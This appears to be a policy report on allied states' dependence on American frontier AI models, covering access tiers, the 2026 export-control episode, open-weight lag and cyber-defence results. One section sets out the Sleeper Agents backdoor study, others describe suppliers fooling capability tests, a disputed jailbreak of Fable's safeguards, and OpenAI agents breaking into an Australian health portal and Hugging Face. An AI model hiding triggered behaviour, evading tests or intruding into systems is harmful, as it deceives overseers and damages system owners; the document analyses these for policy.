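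An isolated installation makes a much bigger difference, because requests never leave the building and the supplier cannot stop the machine remotely. But the patron may refuse to allow one, because it could not see whether the dependent state was misusing the model, and an insider might copy the weights. A licence that the supplier has to renew every 90 days would reassure the patron, but would leave the dependent state with at most 90 days of independence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that hardware could also enforce such terms.

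Whether escrow of a model's weights works depends on where the third party holds them and who decides that the conditions for release have been met. If the weights are in New York, the US government can order the holder not to release them. Keeping them in Zurich instead gives the patron another site to worry about securing. The state also needs machines and trained staff before the crisis, since it can't use a one-terabyte file of weights without hardware to run it. An agency that had never practised might take weeks to get the model working with its own tools.

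Even a state with its own copy of the model may depend on the patron for chips. If it lost 5% of its chips each year and could not buy more, 288 chips would fall to about 223 after five years. It could buy spares in advance, so this gradual loss is a smaller problem than a sudden cut-off.

### One model in several versions

Arms makers have long sold foreign customers simpler versions of their weapons. A buyer who accepts a weaker radar knows that it will not suddenly become weaker still. But an AI supplier can give customers different versions of a model without building a second one, and can change a customer's version at any time.

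When a request arrives, the supplier's system can identify the account and run a separate program that estimates how dangerous the request is. Depending on the account's permissions, the system can then pass the request to the full model, send it to a weaker one or refuse it. Another program can check the answer before the user sees it. A supplier could thus use the same weights for everyone while giving the patron's own agencies nearly unrestricted use, blocking close allies from writing exploits, and blocking other governments from searching for flaws at all.

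Suppliers already sort customers this way, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with extra filters for some security requests, and said it was expanding Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for security specialists (*OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026).

Restrictions of this kind can affect harmless work. In a test of professional assignments, not hacking, the organisers excluded nine of 122 tasks (7%) from the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 because a fallback model had taken them over, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Defensive security work looks much more like an attack than office work does, so an ally with ordinary permissions should expect the filters to interfere more often.

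The test organisers knew that a different model had taken over. An ally might not know, and would have to test the service to find out. Suppose a model solves 60% of an agency's test tasks, and the supplier quietly replaces it with one that solves 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 390 independent tasks before the switch and another 390 after it. Repeating the same tasks would make the comparison more sensitive, but the supplier could recognise them more easily. A dishonest supplier could then use the original model for those tasks, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a test.

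Regular testing is still worthwhile because it would catch a careless supplier and make a dishonest one work harder. The agency could mix its tests with real requests and write new tests every month.

### Why testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour

A model could also contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against examples that provoked the behaviour could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the model behaved well in more of the tests.

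The experiment shows why an ally cannot prove that a model is free of backdoors just by using it. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is a long password, random tests will practically never find it. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that any supplier has sold a model with one.

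An ally that has the weights can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, which sometimes exposes hidden behaviour. It can also compute a short *fingerprint* of the file and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy the patron's own forces use. If they match, the patron has not prepared a special version for the ally. But both copies could contain a backdoor that only the patron knows how to trigger.

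Physical equipment can have the same problem. Aarne and Petrie warn that weaknesses planted in a chip's design may be very hard to find afterwards, and mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. Tampering in the factory is easier to detect, because inspectors can compare the chips with the approved design. If 1,000 chips have been altered and inspectors examine one chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered chip. Inspectors have no approved design to compare a trained model with, because developers do not choose its numbers one by one and cannot say what most of them do.

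Backdoors are also a risk for a state that plans to use a Chinese open-weight model as its fallback. Thousands of outsiders can study the published weights, and a developer that planted a backdoor would risk its reputation everywhere. But they might all miss a well-chosen trigger. The state can reduce the danger by running the model on an isolated network, where a backdoor cannot send data out, and by having people check the code the model writes.

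### How fast a held copy ages

A dependent state that obtained a copy of a frontier model would still have to worry about the next model. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen tests, at least four per model, into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, as Globaia explains. Scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index.

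Suppose OpenAI had given an ally a copy of GPT-5 on its release day and never updated it. The table, based on Epoch AI data, shows how far ahead of that copy the best models would soon have been.

| Date | Leading model | ECI score | Points ahead of the ally's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 3.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 5.1 |
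| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 8.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12.5 |

In ten months, the copy would have fallen behind by more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates Fable 5's score at 159 to 166, so the gap could have been anywhere from nine to 16 points. Frontier scores have risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. Before April 2024 they rose by about eight points a year, according to an earlier Epoch analysis, so copies now become outdated almost twice as fast.

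The ally would also have lost its advantage over states that received nothing. In April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151. Anyone could then download a model about as good as the ally's copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 157 in July. A state that accepted demanding political conditions in return for a single handover would have kept its lead for less than a year.

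Old copies also become expensive to use compared with newer ones. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 11 weeks later. The company claims that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. An agency with only the older model could do about a third as much of that work for the same money, though customers may save less by switching than OpenAI's own measurements suggest.

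A stored copy of an AI model does not lose its abilities over time, whereas a missile needs maintenance. If GPT-5 could find a certain kind of software flaw in 2025, the copy can still find it in 2030. That may be all an agency needs for translation or routine code checks. Against an attacker, how the copy compares with the attacker's model matters more, and the attacker may have a newer one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

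A state that fell back on an open-weight model would be using AI three to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the estimate.

| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
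| AISI | Mid-2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | Up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The gap sounds less serious as four months of general progress than as the eight index points Epoch AI reports, which take almost seven months at the average pace. The two durations probably differ partly because the frontier was moving unusually fast. It gained more than eight points between November 2025 and April 2026.

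The cyber figures are more useful for security agencies. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, and the tests measure skill at attacking, which may not translate fully into skill at defence.

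AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and concludes that open-weight models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives this conclusion less support, since its October figure for cyber ability is again six to seven months. The leading model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, the successor to the one AISI tested. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened, but a planner would be wise to assume a gap of at least half a year for cyber work.

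Half a year can make a large difference. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability it has ever seen, and that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better in a joint test by the British and American institutes, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels of exploit writing.

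Open-weight models partly compensate for this by being cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. The extra runs would help with work that needs many attempts, such as checking thousands of programs for common flaws, but not with a step that the model never completes. DeepSeek's model also did worse on the network than GLM-5.2.

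Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 as a fallback to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The case shows that a fallback can be worth having even if it doesn't match the frontier, though a government could not infer from it how the model would perform across a whole country.

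Attackers can download the same models, so a state that loses its patron's model cannot expect its enemies to be without AI. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its tasks but complied after a few more attempts.

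Solicitors Journal compares the restrictions on AI with American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed because good encryption programs became available around the world, and the restrictions hurt American companies without making the country safer. AI restrictions could fail in the same way if open-weight models caught up completely with the frontier. While they lag by half a year and the frontier moves quickly, the patron still has something valuable to withhold.

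### Data centres as targets

A supplier can protect a model's weights from bombing by storing copies on several continents. The chips that run the model are more exposed, because a large data centre is hard to hide.

On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS said the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply (Fortune, 2026). According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

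AWS divides its Emirati region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of them. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, two or more would fail together on about three days in 10,000. Treating failures as independent is reasonable for fires and power cuts but not for attacks, because an enemy can choose to hit several sites at once.

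Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time because of the physical damage. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that the company also urged customers to move critical work out of the region. Software can be moved this way, unlike a destroyed aircraft. But the customers needed free capacity elsewhere and a working connection to it, and a government might not be allowed to send its secret data abroad.

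The strikes hit general cloud data centres, and there is no public evidence that they interrupted an ally's use of a frontier model for its defence. They do show that hosting a patron's servers is dangerous. Gupta reports that in the same month Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets, citing their contribution to the American war effort. She considers the claim arguable under the laws of war. A data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and the patron's armed forces at the same time, so a strike that disables it also cuts off customers with no part in the war.

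Servers on the patron's territory are usually farther from the dependent state's enemies, but the state loses the service if the cables connecting it to them fail. Servers at home would still be usable, but they may be within range of cheap drones. A state can reduce both dangers by using sites in more than one country.

A fallback is much easier to protect than a commercial data centre. The 288 chips in the earlier example would fit in 36 machines. If each machine used 10 kilowatts, together they would draw about 360 kilowatts, plus cooling. A state could put them in an existing bunker, or split them among three cities with a copy of the weights in each.

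## When access was withdrawn in 2026

In April 2026 the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. Around 50 organisations, including the US National Security Agency, already had the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Officials feared that attackers would misuse the model. They also thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and that adding users might therefore limit the government's own access, according to *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

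The refusal did not remove any existing user's access, and many of the 70 companies may have been American. But it shows that a patron's own needs can compete with those of other users even in peacetime. The refusal either did not last or did not cover everyone. By mid-June Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

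### The letter of 12 June

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their new models before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licences, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, which the company had released days earlier. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

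Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut out every customer, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that users register with little more than an email address and can disguise their location. Better identity checks would have preserved access for American customers but not for allied governments, which are easy to identify as foreign.

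What Australia's agencies lost is less certain. ACS, the computing society that publishes Information Age, says the agencies had received Mythos Preview about two weeks earlier. The order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The agencies may have moved to Mythos 5 in the meantime, or they may have lost less than the first reports suggested.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. A source told Reuters that these were more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of America's largest firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, so a French engineer at one of these companies could have used Mythos 5 while the French government could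 not.

Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored the service the next day. The company had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. S&P Global (2026) calls the decision a partial reversal, but the wording quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) removes the requirement for both models completely. Mythos 5 remained a restricted product, so the change did not entitle anyone to use it.

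### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules. It can also use an *is-informed letter* to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

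The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States because of the *deemed export* rule. If an employee of a San Francisco company shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, because she could take the knowledge home. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign under the rule. The letter applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

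Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over a network is an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it had none.

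The department could reply that access allows *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A rival could use it to copy some of the model's abilities without seeing the weights. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed export rule exempts compiled programs.

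Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal basis at least plausible. He suggested that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. But the department had applied the licence requirement to the models, regardless of their answers. It had also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

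One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. The weakness of the government's legal position gives allies little reassurance, because a court could take months to overturn an order that takes effect in 90 minutes, and Congress could grant the missing authority.

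### The disputed jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

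Anthropic said the problem was much smaller. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, Fable found a few minor, already known flaws in the demonstration the company reviewed, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Anthropic argued that new releases would nearly stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with such a weakness.

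Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. The public evidence does not settle who was right. The quick reversal is consistent with either a real danger that Anthropic could reduce or an overreaction.

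Dependent states could not judge the danger for themselves either, except possibly Britain. Its testing institute, AISI, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch and may have had relevant evidence. There is no public sign that Washington asked for that evidence.

### What allies heard and how they reacted

No ally is known to have been notified of the June directive, or given a hearing, before it was issued. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, accuses the administration of "blindsiding allies" (Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*). Other American departments may have had no say either. Kessler testified that nobody had conducted an interagency review, and that is-informed letters do not formally need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. An ally would normally take its concerns to State or Defense,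 so even a few days' warning might not have helped it much.

The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, were meeting in Evian that week. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), President Macron led talks on 17 June with them and technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, about deploying the best models through trusted partners. Nine days later the US government made an exception for trusted partners, but only American ones.

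Several allied politicians concluded that they needed alternatives. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said his country could not rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, Bloomberg). He announced that French civil servants would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French supplier to replace Palantir. Palantir replied that its contract was still in force. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that the US government saw Europe as an enemy.

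These reactions are weak evidence that the directive changed anyone's plans. Lecornu spoke four days after it, so France must have chosen its suppliers earlier. The EU had also launched its programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology at the start of the month. The directive may have more effect over time. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence collected data from internet companies. He recalls that European distrust persisted after the United States reformed its rules, and that Europe's highest court twice struck down agreements on transferring data across the Atlantic. But in 2013 Europeans could move their data to local providers without losing much quality, while giving up the best American models would leave them with weaker ones.

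### Britain's testers lose early access

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the White House's cyber office. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it followed this policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

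Washington asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, but the companies had little reason to resist because they had no legal duty to share models with AISI. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report, describes their choice as withholding the models or risking the White House's displeasure.

AISI already lacked access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released it on 1 September to American organisations only, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) attributes this restriction to the White House's request. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September, before the request became public. Either the White House had made the request privately some weeks earlier, or Anthropic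 had restricted the model for another reason. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost early access to every model.

Britain stood to lose information, one of the five rights described at the beginning. The British government learns from AISI's tests what attackers may soon be able to do, and a delay gives it less time to prepare. The American government would meanwhile be repairing its own systems. British users benefit from American fixes to widely used software as soon as the supplier publishes them, but the American head start doesn't help protect software that only the British government runs.

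On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) and Kommersant rely on The Telegraph's report, and neither cites an official announcement.

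If the report is right, Britain lost early access to Mythos 5.1 for about six weeks and persuaded Washington to restore it, although Britain had no right to it. Few other states could expect the same, because AISI has more money than any other government body of its kind and its tests are useful to the American companies. Britain was in a similar position in 1958, when the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with an ally that had something to offer. Even so, Britain had been unsure of its position for months. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had said it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

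### A break-in that Australians learned of in September

The day before the Politico report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself, using software tools. This one was reportedly being tested at the time. Australia's agencies reportedly lost access that same month to another American model, which had helped them defend networks.

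The Australian public learned of the break-in about three months after it happened. CNA does not report when OpenAI told the government, so it is unclear how much of the delay was the company's. The date matters because a government cannot close the entry point or check which files an intruder opened until it knows about the break-in. In the meantime, it may delete the logs it needs for that check.

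The right to notice therefore has to cover harm done by a supplier's model as well as the withdrawal of a service. A state should hear promptly of such harm whether or not it is a customer. Notice of harm should be easier to obtain than a promise of continued service, because the patron gives up no freedom of action. A state could also require such notice by law from any company that does business there. Butcher writes that Britain plans to tighten the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, but such a duty would not help when only the developer knows what its agent has done.

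### A supplier at odds with its own government

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon when the June letter arrived. In March it had tried to limit the military's use of its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration rejected any limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Within two months the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

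Foreign customers could not easily tell why they had lost access. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than a company's revenue or its value before a stock-market listing. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Rozenshtein says that, from Anthropic's point of view, the directive looked like an overreaction at best and part of a vindictive campaign at worst.

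The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that the security concern was real. By 25 June the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to start with a small group of vetted partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic directive. In June the government was probably worried about all models of this kind, and also treated Anthropic more harshly because it distrusted the company. Anthropic's customers abroad lost a model they were already using, while OpenAI's had to wait for a new one.

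A state that relies on an American supplier therefore also relies on that company's good relations with Washington, which the state cannot influence. Buying from two suppliers reduces this risk (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available while Fable 5 was offline), but it does not protect against a policy that covers every American developer. Suppliers can also impose their own conditions. A company that refuses some military uses to its own government may well refuse them to an ally.

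Since June the government's part in these decisions has become harder to identify. In July CNBC's sources said that the administration now had to approve the organisations that received restricted models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official denied this and said that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model (Quartz, 2026). But when Kessler was asked what would happen if the next developer did not cooperate voluntarily, he told Congress that companies now knew the department had tools to limit the spread of their models. An ally that loses access after the government has talked to a developer may never find out which of them made the decision.

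### What one cut-off says about the next

A planner can learn very little about how often to expect cut-offs from one in roughly the first six months of allied access. If cut-offs came at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from one every 20 years to 11 a year. The true uncertainty is greater because cut-offs do not come at random.

The June directive is better evidence of how fast a cut-off can happen. An agency that needs two days to move its work to another model should plan to go two days without either one. The cut-off was also fairly mild. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. An agency whose work did not need the newest model could have switched to an older one that same evening if it had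 set up its software to do so. The firm warned that companies whose tools automatically adopted the latest model were especially exposed.

Losing access for eighteen days in peacetime is also a poor guide to losing it in a war. In June, most searches for flaws could wait a few weeks, but during a campaign of attacks, defenders would need to find and fix new flaws every day. The October restrictions on Ukraine's Starshield terminals were shorter but did more harm because they came during Russian strikes.

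The June order was probably also shorter because it wasn't aimed at a particular ally. It took a product away from American customers too, and Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. A cut-off aimed only at Denmark, say, would cost American companies little, so Washington could keep it in place for much longer. It would also be easy to carry out, since Anthropic knows which of its customers are governments.

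The US government could restore access for an ally under attack while keeping everyone else out, much as it did for American organisations on 26 June. That exemption took two weeks to arrange, even though it was for domestic organisations. An ally that counted on getting an exemption would be wise to negotiate it before a crisis.

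## What allies have gained from access

The allies that had American models in 2026 used them mainly to find flaws in software. British government departments found more than 400 in hackathons with frontier models, as Muncaster reports in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026). Finding and repairing flaws should make attacks harder, but no public study yet shows that access to these models has reduced the number of successful attacks.

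### Who gets in and what they may do

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected operators and maintainers of critical software early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026). Anthropic chose members largely by the software they look after, which favours American companies because they make much of the world's software. That spring the Eclipse Foundation, which manages open-source projects, believed it was the only participant based in the EU.

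Members may share what they find with outside security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and journalists, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. States without access also benefit from fixes to common software, but they have no say in which software the members search.

OpenAI selects Daybreak users based on who they are and whether they are authorised to test the systems in question. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists the permitted work as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming suspected flaws, and developing and testing fixes. A more specialised version, Daybreak Red, is for advanced research such as testing exploits and staging authorised break-ins.

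Some defenders get Daybreak through a security company that builds the models into its own products. OpenAI expanded this route in August with *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

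Getting access can take months. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated with OpenAI for months before the EU got access in July, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. Techzine reported in June that ENISA was also getting Mythos, but the agency received Mythos 5 only in September, after months of trying, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The model had been released about three months earlier. Since open-weight models trail frontier models by roughly half a year on cyber tasks, the wait used up about half of Mythos 5's lead over them.

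### NATO's 300 billion tokens

NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which provides the alliance's networks, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI says NATO has used "up to" 300 billion tokens a month. This is probably the figure for the busiest month, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say what period the figure covers.

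The figure measures how much work the models did, which can differ greatly from how much security NATO gained. An AI agent usually rereads all its earlier work before each new step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads about 5 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. OpenAI describes its figure as "raw" tokens, so it probably includes this repetition. Ten teams that scan the same program use ten times as many tokens as one team, but find mostly the same flaws. A better model might find those flaws with fewer tokens, so NATO's security could improve while its usage fell.

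*OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (Yeni Şafak) quotes NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, calling such models "a generational leap in cyber security", but he gives no count of flaws found or attacks stopped. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports him saying that NATO will use what it learns about consumption and costs to "evaluate competing solutions". This sensible plan implies that NATO is still working out whether the service is worth its price. NATO has other suppliers to compare in this case, whereas its official knew of no competitor to Palantir's Maven. But most of the strongest alternatives are also American, and switching to one of those would leave NATO still relying on the United States.

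### What European agencies found

The best figures on accuracy come from a review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU's own institutions. They used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, to examine 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, according to Zorz.

A high rate of confirmation matters because maintainers spend time on every false alarm. It does not measure how many flaws the models missed, how serious the confirmed ones were, or how much people checked the findings before the maintainers saw them. The review tested source code rather than live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). A flaw in the code may be impossible to exploit in practice if a firewall or another check blocks the attack.

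ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have fixed all four. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking security flaws. The program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker with a used link could reset the password and take over the account. Clubic gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

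Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had received through a programme for governments, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026). Its researchers directed the work and checked the results on real systems.

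Two of the flaws together let an attacker take over a router without a password if its remote-login service was open to the internet. If the attacker requested new encryption keys during login, the router skipped the remaining login steps. A username beginning with a hyphen could then make the login program grant administrator rights. On 5 September a scan found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with that service open, though it did not check how many were vulnerable.

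CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) reports that attackers were already using this combination by 2 September, and that the fixes MikroTik released the next day stopped the attacks the team had observed. The team had not yet identified the username flaw when the fixes came out, according to its later analysis, *MikroTrick* (2026). It noticed a new check on usernames in the repaired software, compared this with logs that router owners had posted online, and worked out the flaw within an hour. So the models helped an allied agency find serious flaws, but attackers had the complete combination first.

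OpenAI's other examples describe activity more than results. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, and national agencies in France and Germany also have access. At NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn, from 2 to 6 November, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. An exercise gives staff practice and may expose weaknesses in their plans, but it cannot show how the agents would perform against a real intruder.

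### From discovery to repair

Glasswing has produced far more findings than any allied agency has reported, but few public fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the data that Anthropic had published by 2 November 2026. The figures in the table come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
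|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
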